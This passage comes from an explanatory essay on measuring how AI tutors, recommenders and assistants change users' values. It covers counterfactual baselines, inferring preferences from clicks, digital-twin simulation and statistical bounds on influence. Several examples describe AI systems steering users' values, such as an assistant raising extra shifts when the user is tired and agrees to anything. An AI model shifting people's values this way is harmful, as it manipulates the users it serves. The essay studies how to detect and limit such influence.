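Comparing distributions can miss some influence, though. Suppose that without the tutor Leo would end at 0.80 with an inspiring teacher and 0.60 with a dull one. With the tutor, he pays less attention to the inspiring teacher and ends at 0.60, but he makes up for the dull one and ends at 0.80. If he is equally likely to get either teacher, the distributions of final values with and without the tutor are identical, even though the tutor changes the result whichever teacher he has. To detect this, a researcher would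 have to compare the distributions separately for each teacher. The same should apply to any other event that makes a large difference and that the tutor cannot affect.

### Values nobody could have assessed beforehand

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her main example is becoming a parent, the choice that Pettigrew faced. Carroll and colleagues cite Edna Ullmann-Margalit's related argument that when a decision changes the self, it also changes the basis for judging whether the decision was rational.

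Education can do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose Leo has no opinion of proofs in September. The tutor is the first person to show him how to prove a theorem, and by the end of the year proofs are what he cares about most.

The divergence is hard to calculate when a policy gives someone a value they would not otherwise have had. Suppose that in September Leo gave a weight of 0.6 to marks and 0.4 to friends, and that without the AI tutor those weights would have stayed the same. With the tutor, he ends at 0.3 for marks, 0.3 for friends and 0.4 for proofs. If we count only marks and friends, the weights differ by 0.3 and 0.1, so the divergence is 0.4. If we also enter a zero for proofs in the baseline, it doubles to 0.8. But that zero treats a boy who has never seen a proof as if he had seen some and didn't care for them.

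Such experiences also weaken any test that lets the counterfactual person judge the outcome, as the natural-shifts reward does. A Leo who had never seen a proof would not know enough to judge the Leo who loves them. But the actual Leo does not know what he would have found in the school play if he had spent his evenings there, so he is not the obvious judge either.

This problem is more serious the more often AI systems have such effects. If the tutor only makes Leo keener on something he already knew, his earlier self could assess the change well enough. But the problem is greatest for the changes people tend to value most in education, so it is hard to dismiss as a rare exception.

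### Comparing two named policies

The best reply to these difficulties is to compare two named policies instead of looking for Leo's natural values. The researcher also specifies when the policies begin to differ and what everyone else is using. The difference between the two resulting distributions is then well defined, whether or not anyone can measure it. Nobody has to decide which distribution is natural, or whether a natural course would deserve any authority.

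Comparing the distributions of outcomes under two specific policies deals with most of the problem, because it allows for chance and specifies what happens to Leo's classmates as well as to Leo. "A ban on AI tutors in all schools from next September, with the money going to video courses" is specific enough for this comparison, while "a society without AI" is too vague. Many practical decisions need nothing more. For example, a company choosing between two versions of a tutor can compare them directly. Transformative experience remains a difficulty, because the size of the gap still depends on how the researcher records a value that exists in only one of the histories. This affects how distance is measured, but both histories are still well defined.

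The reply helps less when a designer wants to penalise influence. Suppose a plainer tutor would leave Leo at 0.50, where the present one leaves him at 0.70. The difference between them is 0.20 whatever the baseline, but which tutor influences him less depends on the baseline. If the baseline is his values in September, the plainer tutor influences him less, with a gap of 0.10 against 0.30. The present tutor influences him less if the baseline is the values he would have had in the society where the club survived, since its gap is then 0.05 and the plainer tutor's is 0.25.

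An auditor can publish both results and name the baseline for each, but the designer of a training objective has to choose, because the objective needs a single score. Combining several baselines, as Carroll and colleagues did in 2022 with initial preferences and a random feed, still requires the designer to choose how much weight to give each one.

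## Whether a person's counterfactual values can be inferred from behaviour

Naming two policies defines what a divergence in values means, but we still have to estimate its size for a person who has lived under only one of them. Companies usually record what their system showed each person and what the person did next. Carroll and colleagues (2022) describe how to use such records to estimate the values people would have held under a different recommender. Their penalty on departures from natural change depends on this step, because computing it for real people requires estimating both sets of values.

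### From clicks to values

The method treats a person's preferences as part of a hidden state, which also includes anything else that affects their later behaviour, such as what they expect to see next. The state changes in response to what the recommender shows them. An observer sees only the feeds and the clicks.

To connect the two, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, a rule linking people's values to the choices they make. Theirs is a standard one called the conditional logit:

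P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the feed) · exp(β · value of x to the user)

The number β measures how consistently the user picks what they value most. Suppose a feed is half cookery and half politics, and the user values cookery 1 point more. If β is 0, they click at random. If it is 1, they pick cookery about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 4, about 98 per cent. An observer who knows β can infer how much more someone values cookery from how often they pick it.

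The researchers then train a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on the records. At each point in a user's history, it takes in the feeds and clicks so far and outputs a probability for each preference u the user might have at the next step. The choice model turns these probabilities into a prediction of the next click:

P(next click | history, next feed) = Σᵤ P(next click | u, next feed) · P(u | history)

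Training compares the prediction with the actual click and adjusts the network to make that click more likely. The training data don't include anyone's preferences. The network learns to output whatever preferences best predict the clicks under the assumed choice model, and in doing so it learns how preferences tend to change. In earlier simulations, researchers had to write the rules for that change by hand.

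To forecast a user's values under a new policy, the program extends the real history with simulated steps. At each step, the network estimates the user's current preferences, the new policy picks a feed, and the program draws a click at random from the predicted probabilities, then adds the feed and click to the history. Each run gives one possible future, and averaging many runs shows how likely each outcome is.

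### Starting again from the beginning

To estimate how a person would have developed if another policy had run from the start, Carroll and colleagues use two more networks.

The first works backwards. It learns to predict a user's first click from everything that came after it, and so to estimate the preferences they had when they arrived. The program then adds the evidence from the first click itself:

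P(u₀ | whole record) ∝ P(first click | u₀, first feed) · P(u₀ | later record)

where u₀ stands for the initial preferences. The second network takes this estimate and learns to reconstruct the user's actual history from it. Once it can do that, the program can go back to the first step and simulate a different policy from there. Neither network needs to see a real counterfactual during training.

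The procedure recovers people's initial preferences but not the rest of their initial state. Two people who start with the same tastes but different expectations of the feed might develop differently, and the method could not fully account for that.

A strong influence can also erase the evidence of where a person started. In the original example, Ruth's assistant closes a tenth of her distance to 0.9 each month. Any initial difference between two users' values therefore shrinks by a tenth each month, and 28 per cent of it is left after a year. If a researcher at that point had only Ruth's latest conversations and misjudged her present value by 0.03, the estimate of her starting value would be off by about 0.11, which is more than the whole divergence at month three. Logs of her first conversations would help a great deal, if the company kept them.

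In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues could skip simulating clicks when training the network to predict preferences under their baseline, the random recommender, because it offers the same even mix at every step whatever the user clicks. This shortcut would not work with a baseline assistant that replies to what Ruth writes.

### Exact and estimated scores

They tested the method on the simulated users described earlier, whose true preferences they could look up. They used 7,500 ten-step histories for training and another 2,500 for checking. Conditions were favourable, because the network had the correct choice model and half the histories came from a recommender that showed the random baseline's feed 80 per cent of the time.

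The network estimated users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of change, and it did about as well at recovering their initial preferences. It also reproduced the average drift of 1,000 users under random recommendations. Its estimates of individual users' counterfactual preferences were somewhat worse, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to the imprecise starting point and the change of policy.

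The harder test was to score whole recommenders. The table compares exact and estimated results for four long-horizon systems, two trained on the true simulated users and two on the network's imitation of those users. D is again the content's score by current preferences minus its score by natural preferences, calculated here from the paper's scores.

| Recommender | Score by natural preferences, exact | Same, estimated | D from natural, exact | Same, estimated |
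|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, no penalty | −1.09 | 2.05 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Trained on true users, with penalty | 4.57 | 3.88 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Trained on imitation users, no penalty | −1.83 | 1.48 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Trained on imitation users, with penalty | 4.43 | 4.41 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

The estimates correctly rank both penalised systems ahead of both unpenalised ones, so a company using them only to decide whether to add the penalty would have decided correctly. The imitation users were also good enough to train on. The penalised recommender trained on them reached a combined score of 15.52 with the true users, close to the 16.05 of the one trained on the true users.

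It would have been wrong about the size of the problem. For the first recommender, the estimated D is about 41 per cent of the true D. The estimate implies that the people its users would otherwise have become would have quite liked the recommender's content, when in fact they would have disliked it. Most of the error, 3.14 of 5.05 points, is in the score by natural preferences, which is the counterfactual part.

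The estimates of D are too low for the two large values and too high for the two small ones. They also reverse the order within each pair, where the true values differ by only about a third of a point. An auditor who rejected any system with an estimated D above 4 would have passed the recommender with the highest true D of the four. The simulation was built so that the method could work, so the estimates are unlikely to be more accurate for real people.

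### Different values, same behaviour

The method can only infer values from clicks because it assumes a choice model. A user who picks cookery 73 per cent of the time may value it 1 point more than politics and have a β, or consistency of choice, of 1. They may also value it only a quarter of a point more and have a β of 4, since the formula depends only on the product of the two. If their rate later rises to 98 per cent, either their preference for cookery over politics has become four times as strong or they have become four times as consistent in acting on it. Both would produce the same clicks, although only the first is a change in values.

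Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of preferences can fit the same choices. They did not find this a problem in their experiments, because they had built their network to represent preferences as a few smooth peaks on a circle, which suited their simulated users. Nobody knows what shape would suit real people's values.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", the rule by which the person turns that reward function into actions, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

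Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, isn't enough to infer a person's values from her behaviour. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit, such as that she is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does, or that she is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite. More observations don't help, because these explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. To choose between them, a modeller has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

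People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often guess well, so the theorem doesn't make inference hopeless. But whether we find any divergence can depend on which assumption we make. Suppose Ruth starts accepting every extra shift a few months after she gets her assistant. She may now care more about work, or she may care about it as much as before, but the assistant mentions the shifts late in the evening, when she is tired and agrees to anything. If we assume she chooses equally well at all hours, we will conclude that her values have changed.

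Language models face a version of this problem when they infer what a user wants. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all work in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations or that they want family doctors. The researchers showed nine models up to 40 choices in which a value, such as avoiding harm, always came with a superficial feature, such as formal language. They then separated the two and asked which option the same user would pick. The models followed the value 30 per cent of the time on average, and less than 50 per cent of the time even when told to look for it. The earlier choices fitted both answers equally well, so following the feature was not strictly a mistake, but the result suggests that models asked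 to infer someone's values will tend to infer shallower preferences instead.

The choice model can also be wrong. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network incorrect values of β, its estimates stayed close to the exact calculation, though larger errors made them worse. Better choice models also predicted clicks better, so a company could improve a bad model by checking how well it predicts clicks. But this check can't distinguish between two models that predict clicks equally well, which is the case Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The simulated users also had to click on something at every step, whereas real users can close the app. Even a correct choice model recovers only what drives someone's behaviour in the moment, which Carroll and colleagues point out may not be what the person wants in the long run.

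### Policies unlike any in the record

A new policy leads people into situations that don't appear in the data. Carroll and colleagues hope that real records, collected under many different recommenders, will be varied enough for the network to handle these situations. They also expect that modelling real users will take much more data than modelling simulated ones, because real people's preferences depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect from a feed.

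*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) examines what a researcher can and cannot check when using a digital twin, a computer model of a particular person that can be run under both the treatment and the control. The researcher can compare the twin's results with what happened under the condition the person actually experienced. To trust the result for the other condition, they have to assume that the twin is accurate there too. This is plausible if the two conditions are alike, such as two doses of the same drug, but much less so if one is unlike anything in the data. The assumption might hold for two versions of Ruth's assistant, but it might not hold for life without an assistant if everyone in the company's records has one.

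Small errors in the simulator matter because the effects being estimated are also small. Laudy proves a limit on the error in an average effect. Suppose that, under both conditions, the simulated chance of a value falling below any given level is within five percentage points of the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated average effect can still be wrong by as much as 0.10, about the size of Ruth's divergence at month three. Errors can also build up over many steps, even if the simulator is well calibrated at each one. A simulator that gets both distributions exactly right may still be wrong about individuals, because no data show how the same person's outcomes under the two conditions are related.

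There seems to be no published test of the 2022 method on real users, though companies may have run their own. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites the method as one of two works that learn from data how preferences change, instead of taking a model from the literature. The other, *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023), uses real records, and its model tracked how readers' interests moved between categories of books. But it deals mainly with changes that have outside causes, not those that recommendations produce.

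A company could test the method by giving a new recommender to randomly chosen users and comparing their clicks with the method's forecast. A close match would be a reason to trust the method's predictions of behaviour, but it would not show that the method had inferred the users' values correctly, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give.

### How much answers change anyway

People often answer the same question about their values differently a few days later, even when nobody has tried to influence them. This is a problem for asking people what they value instead of inferring it from their behaviour.

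In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 such choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

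Some of this variation was noise, such as lapses of attention, but probably not all of it. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which noise alone would not produce. Some participants seemed to settle on simpler rules that took fewer facts about the patients into account, while others simply seemed inconsistent.

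Surveys on other subjects give similar figures. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) analysed data in which people switched sides on 8.1 per cent of political questions after ten days. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked US adults about their finances and the economy. Depending on the question, 15 to 32 per cent gave a different answer four weeks later. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the questions offered different numbers of possible answers.

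Instability sets a noise floor, a size below which we can learn very little from a change in one person's answers. Suppose a survey of Ruth's values is typically off by 0.05. The difference between two surveys is then typically off by about 0.07, so a real shift of 0.10 would barely stand out, even if we knew that the assistant had caused all of it. Asking more questions, or repeating them, reduces the error. So does averaging over many people, which is one reason randomised studies can detect effects that nobody could find in a single user.

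### Simulating a named person

Researchers have recently tried giving a language model a description of a real person and asking it to answer as that person would. If this worked well, it might replace the networks that Carroll and colleagues had to train. Someone could then simulate Ruth with and without her assistant and compare the two.

The best results are for predicting what people think now. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites simulations based on two-hour interviews that matched people's survey answers 72.8 per cent of the time. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the simulations were not far below the highest accuracy anyone could expect.

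High agreement can be misleading, though, because people resemble each other. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built a digital twin of each person from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. The twins scored 0.748 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but the same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise finds that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual.

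To serve as a counterfactual, the twin must also change as the person would. In one study, Peng and colleagues asked 1,001 people how strongly they supported a universal basic income, had them write an argument for the other side, and asked again. On a scale of 0 to 100, people moved towards the other side by 6.17 points on average and their twins by 2.80. The spread differed much more, because some people changed their minds a lot and others not at all, while nearly all the twins made the same small adjustment (the standard deviation was 14.80 for people and 2.43 for twins). People with extreme views also tended to move less, whereas twins with extreme views moved more. The instructions to people and twins differed slightly, which may explain part of the gap in the averages.

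In another of their studies, people and their twins rated job advertisements, some of which said that the firm used an algorithm to choose whom to hire. The twins' answers closely estimated the effect on people's willingness to apply. But mentioning the algorithm lowered people's ratings of how sociable the workplace would be by 0.59 points, and their twins' ratings by only 0.09. Someone who had only the twins' answers could not have known which of the two estimates to trust.

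Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared real and simulated changes of view person by person. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three subjects, including weight-loss drugs and penalty shoot-outs, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each participant. When given a participant's real starting view, five of the six models showed no overall bias in the final views they predicted. Their average error was still between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

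When the models had to guess the starting view from a person's demographics and personality, their predictions failed altogether. This is a problem for any attempt to simulate from the beginning what would have happened, because the researcher doesn't have the starting values. Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift". In a simulation with many rounds, each round starts from the simulated views of the last, so even a simulation that begins with real views will gradually diverge from them. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) likewise finds that twins based on demographics and personality diverge systematically from the people they represent.

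Simulated people can also change their opinions when nothing has influenced them. Over ten days, real people switched sides on 8.1 per cent of questions, while personas that Bang and colleagues simulated with one model and ordinary prompts switched on 14.9 to 18.1 per cent. Comparing two such runs would therefore show a lot of opinion change that nothing had caused. Bang and colleagues made their personas steadier by giving each one fixed priorities and fixed departures from its party's usual positions. They drew these at random from a general pattern, so the method makes the simulated population more realistic but does not reproduce any particular person more accurately.

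The longest of these tests followed real people for eight weeks. Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,034 US adults three times between September and November 2026. Their system used the first survey and later public news to predict how each person's confidence in the economy would change. Predicted changes in the gaps between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or people with and without shares, correlated with the real changes at 0.93. The correlation for individuals, after allowing for where each person started, was 0.089, which is better than chance but accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. It was close to zero in the first four weeks, when there was little major news.

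Their test was also easier in one respect than estimating a counterfactual, because everyone lived through the same election and the same fall in share prices, and a later survey could check the prediction. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) lists simulating people over long periods as an unsolved task for language models. The models that Shen and colleagues tested were better at predicting changes in individuals' beliefs, but those changes happened within a single conversation. None of these studies compared simulated individuals with real ones who had spent months with different assistants. For now, a simulation might give a reasonable estimate of an assistant's average effect on people like Ruth, but there is little reason to trust its prediction for Ruth herself.

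## What can be bounded without knowing any individual's counterfactual

A researcher who can't simulate Ruth can still learn about people like her from a randomised trial. Suppose a company randomly assigns thousands of people to one of two assistants, A and B, and surveys their values a year later. Half the people with A end at 0.4 and half at 0.6. The results for B are the same, so the average effect of having one assistant instead of the other is zero.

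It doesn't follow that the choice of assistant made no difference. Perhaps everyone would have ended at the same value with either one. Or perhaps everyone who ended at 0.4 with A would have ended at 0.6 with B, and the other way round, in which case the choice moved every single person by 0.2. If s is the share of people who would have ended in the other half, then

average individual gap = 0.2 × s

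and s could be anything from 0 to 1. The average gap could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.2.

Recruiting more people would not narrow this range. Each participant uses only one assistant, so the trial reveals two separate distributions and never how they fit together. *Statistical Inference in Causal Partial Identification with Smooth Densities* (2026) makes the general point that two populations can pair up their outcomes differently and still produce identical data. (The path-specific effects that Farquhar and colleagues use in training are out of reach for a related reason.)

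### The smallest and largest average gap

Statisticians call a way of pairing up two distributions a coupling. When values lie on a single scale, two couplings give the extreme cases. Let F be the distribution of final values under one policy and G the distribution under the other, and write F⁻¹(u) for the value at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest person to 1 for the highest. Then

∫ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du ≤ average individual gap ≤ ∫ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(1 − u)| du

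with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The left side pairs people of equal rank and is known as the Wasserstein-1 distance. The right side pairs the highest with the lowest. Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026), in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*, derive both limits and show that nobody can improve on them from the two distributions alone.

Suppose a quarter of people end at each of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 under a baseline policy, while a quarter end at each of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 under a career-minded assistant. The average effect is 0.10. The table gives three couplings that fit these results equally well. Each cell shows where a group would end with the assistant.

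| Coupling | Baseline 0.2 | Baseline 0.4 | Baseline 0.6 | Baseline 0.8 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| One group leaps | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Highest with lowest | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

Pairing equal ranks gives the smallest gap because, when two pairs are in opposite order, swapping their destinations never increases the total distance. In the second row, one group goes from 0.2 to 0.9 and the other from 0.4 to 0.3, for a total of 0.8. If the two groups swapped destinations, the total would be 0.6.

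In the second row, the assistant makes people more career-minded by 0.10 on average, yet three quarters of them end up caring less about work than they would have under the baseline. The data can't rule this out, but they do imply that at least a quarter of people must have ended up caring more about work with the assistant. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives the best possible limits on the share of people whose individual effect lies below any chosen size. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) adds that earlier limits of this kind are exact for only one size at a time, so an auditor who combined the limits for several sizes could describe a set of effects that no population could have.

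The lower limit is the more useful of the two. If the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups is 0.10, the choice of policy shifted people by at least 0.10 on average, whatever we assume about how values change. This ignores sampling error, which makes two groups look slightly different even when the policies have the same effect. The limit doesn't show whether everyone moved by that much or half the people moved twice as far, because both couplings can give the same smallest average gap. *Shape-constrained density estimation with Wasserstein projection* (2026) notes that the best coupling is certain to be unique only for versions of the distance that penalise long moves more than proportionately, which Wasserstein-1 doesn't.

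The upper limit is usually too high to be much use, because it depends mostly on how varied people are. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 under both policies, the upper limit on the average gap is 0.5, even if the two assistants are the same program under different names. Economists had the same problem when evaluating social programmes. Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, concluded that such classical inequalities aren't very informative about the distribution of a programme's effects, and looked for further information to add.

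### What narrows the range

Researchers can narrow the limits by using what they measured about people before the trial began. They can calculate the limits separately for groups of people with similar traits and then average the results, which excludes any coupling that pairs very different people.

Suppose a survey taken before people used assistant A or B had divided them into two equal groups, the less and the more career-minded. With either assistant, 80 per cent of the first group end at 0.4 and 20 per cent at 0.6, while 80 per cent of the second group end at 0.6 and 20 per cent at 0.4. At most 40 per cent of each group can then have a different outcome under A than under B, which happens if the 20 per cent in the minority under A are all different people from the 20 per cent in the minority under B. The average gap between a person's two outcomes is therefore at most 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08,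 compared with at most 0.20 without the survey.

Knowing people's traits can also raise the lower limit. Suppose everyone in the first group ended at 0.4 with A and 0.6 with B, and everyone in the second group ended at 0.6 with A and 0.4 with B. The overall distributions would still match, but we would know that the average gap was exactly 0.20.

This approach assumes nothing new about how people change, but it requires measuring traits before the assistant has had a chance to affect them. With a precise trait, such as an exact starting score, hardly any two people match, so a group may contain one person who used A and nobody who used B. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport*, find that using traits can shrink the range substantially, but that the obvious method, putting the observed frequencies straight into the formula, can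 fail to approach the right answer however much data researchers collect. *Partial Identification under High-Dimensional Potential Outcomes and Confounders via Optimal Transport* (2026) reviews a compromise that allows couplings between people with different traits but penalizes the difference, which gives tighter limits as the penalty rises.

The same paper addresses the harder case of value states with many dimensions. Once Ruth's values include family, friends and faith as well as work, people no longer have a single rank, so the simple formulas above don't apply. A smallest average gap still exists, but estimating it takes far more data. The paper proposes looking for a few directions in which the two distributions differ most, which works well if the assistant affects only a few aspects of what people care about.

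A stronger assumption, which narrows the range further, is that people keep their rank. Economists call this rank invariance. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) explains it as allowing a policy to shift or stretch a distribution without reshuffling the people in it. If it holds, the range narrows to a single number, and we can estimate the effect on Ruth herself. Suppose her 0.663 after three months puts her above 70 per cent of the people who used the assistant, and the person above 70 per cent of those who didn't is at 0.560. We would then conclude that the assistant moved Ruth by 0.103.

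According to the paper, the assumption is a fair approximation when people differ from each other in lasting ways and chance matters little. An assistant that pulls everyone towards 0.9 would keep people in the same order, but one that persuades the most ambitious users to slow down and the least ambitious to chase promotion might change that order.

Rank invariance selects the equal-rank coupling, which always gives the smallest average gap the data allow. For assistants A and B, that gap would be zero. A company that assumes rank invariance when it reports its own influence is therefore choosing the figure most favourable to itself. The assumption fails exactly when an assistant changes people's rank order.

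Researchers can partly check this assumption. *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) used a version of it to estimate how much job loss reduced workers' earnings, then applied the same method to workers who had kept their jobs. Those workers' earnings ranks were strongly related over time but not identical, so the method found differences in "effect" even though none of them had lost a job. The differences among displaced workers seemed too large for such shifts in rank to explain entirely. A trial of assistants could run the same check on its control group. Many people answer moral questions differently from one week to the next, so their ranks would probably shift considerably.

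A weaker assumption, rank similarity, allows a person's rank to differ by chance between the two policies, as long as similar people have the same distribution of possible ranks under both. *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables* (2025) explains that rank invariance is the strongest form of rank similarity. Rank similarity is easier to believe, but it no longer yields a figure for Ruth, because her rank could differ between policies.

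### A bound from the policies alone

All of this requires a trial and a survey of people's values, but another bound requires neither. It rests on the idea that if two assistants nearly always write the same things, the people who use them can't turn out very differently. The steps below apply standard results to Ruth.

Write hₜ for everything that has happened up to step t, including Ruth's hidden value states. The assistant sends a message mₜ with probability p(mₜ | hₜ), using whatever part of the history it can see. Ruth then replies, and her values may change. Call the probability of her particular response R(hₜ, mₜ). The probability of a whole history is the product of all these terms. Under a baseline policy b, each p becomes b, but R stays the same, because the same woman is reading the messages. When we divide one probability by the other, every R cancels:

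P(history | p) / P(history | b) = ∏ₜ p(mₜ | hₜ) / b(mₜ | hₜ)

However complicated Ruth is, nothing about her is left in this ratio except through the histories at which we evaluate it.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average logarithm of such a ratio, taken over the histories that p produces. It is zero when two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the divergence between whole histories is the expected sum of the divergences at each step:

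KL(histories) = E[ Σₜ KL( p(· | hₜ) ‖ b(· | hₜ) ) ]

where E is the average over histories under p. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove this for conversations with a language model, and *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the same decomposition for agents in general.

Ruth's value trajectory is one part of the history, and looking at only part of the history can't make the two policies easier to tell apart. The divergence between the distributions of her value trajectory under the two policies is therefore no larger than the divergence between the distributions of the history. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, and *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a short derivation of the inequality.

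The last step turns nats into something easier to interpret. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Pinsker's inequality, which Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, states and proves, limits it:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

If values lie between 0 and 1, their averages under the two policies can't differ by more than TV either.

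Suppose Ruth receives 100 messages and the policies differ by 0.001 nats at each one. That is roughly the difference between an assistant that brings up work in 50 per cent of its messages and an otherwise identical one that does so in 52.2 per cent. The total difference is 0.1 nats, and √(0.1/2) is about 0.22. Her expected value state can therefore differ by at most about 0.22 between the policies, and the chance of any particular outcome, such as her leaving her job, by at most about 22 percentage points.

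The bound applies to each person separately, using that person's own total, so opposite movements can't cancel as they can in a trial's average. If the total averages 0.1 nats across all users, the average size of the individual gaps in expected values is also at most about 0.22. Some people's gaps could still be larger. If the two versions differ only when a user mentions divorce, and one user in a hundred does, an average of 0.1 nats means 10 nats for each of those users, which is too much for the bound to limit their gaps.

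A company can also compute the bound before it releases an update. Total variation is the same whichever policy comes first, so KL in either direction bounds it, and the company can choose the direction that needs only logs from the current version. It works out how likely the new version would have been to send each logged message, then averages the logarithm of the ratio of the current version's probability to the new version's. Training can control the same quantity, since the objective that Lang and colleagues use subtracts a penalty for the KL between a model's whole conversations and those of a reference policy.

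### Where the bound stops working

But nats add up quickly. The table shows how the limit on the difference in average values grows over a conversation at 0.001 nats a message. The last column uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), which Canonne recommends for large divergences.

| Messages | Total nats | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
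| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.997 |

At 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference to 1, which is already the full length of the scale. Someone who gets 20 messages a day reaches that point in 100 days. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality always gives a limit below 1, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) calculates that it is tighter than Pinsker's above about 1.594 nats. But the limit there is already close to 0.9, which is too high to reassure a designer.

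Real assistants would probably reach 2 nats much sooner. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and per-token divergences add up just as per-message divergences do. If two versions differ by only 0.001 nats per token, a 200-token reply contributes 0.2 nats, and ten such replies reach 2 nats.

When the baseline is silence, the bound is infinite from the first word, because a silent system gives every message zero probability and the ratio p/b divides by zero. Reversing the direction of the divergence barely helps. If the assistant would stay silent one time in a hundred, the divergence of silence from the assistant is log 100, or 4.6 nats, at a single step. The method therefore suits comparisons between two versions of a product, but it can't bound how far an assistant moves people from the lives they would have led without one.

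The bound is loose because it counts every difference in wording, however trivial. If one version always signs off with "Best" and the other with "Cheers", the divergence is infinite, though neither word is likely to change Ruth's values. A designer could count only the differences that affect people's values, but identifying those requires a model of the person, and the bound was meant to work without one.

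It also depends on R staying the same, which fails if Ruth behaves differently because she has read in the news that her assistant has changed. Kanwal and Tran distinguish what an AI system does from the design of the interaction around it, such as how an app frames options or asks for feedback. If an update changes both, the calculation has to cover both. It also has to cover other people, because a bound computed from Leo's messages alone would leave out the effect of his classmates' tutors on the mathematics club. Treating the whole class as one history would include that effect, but 30 students with 100 messages each would bring the total to 3 nats.

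### Choosing a distance

These methods measure different things, so an assistant can score zero on one even if it moves everyone according to another. The table compares four measures for four simple cases. "Paired people" is the average distance between each person's two outcomes, which nobody can observe.

| What the assistant does | Expected states | Wasserstein-1 | Total variation | Paired people |
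|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves everyone from 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Moves everyone from 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Moves half from 0.50 to 0.40 and half to 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Makes those at 0.40 and those at 0.60 change places | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence uses the distance between expected states. This distance is the easiest to estimate, but it misses the third case, in which the assistant has divided a population that used to agree. They suggest Wasserstein distance as an option when preferences are themselves probability distributions, but their formula would still miss this case because it averages the preference states before measuring the distance.

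Wasserstein-1 and total variation both detect the split by comparing distributions. Wasserstein-1 is more informative about the size of a shift, since total variation gives the same score to a shift of 0.01 as to a shift of 0.10. Total variation is useful mainly because Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, total variation is never smaller than Wasserstein-1, so the same bound applies to Wasserstein-1.

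Only the distance between paired people detects the fourth case. Wasserstein-1 is the smallest value that distance could have, so an auditor who reports it should call it a lower bound.

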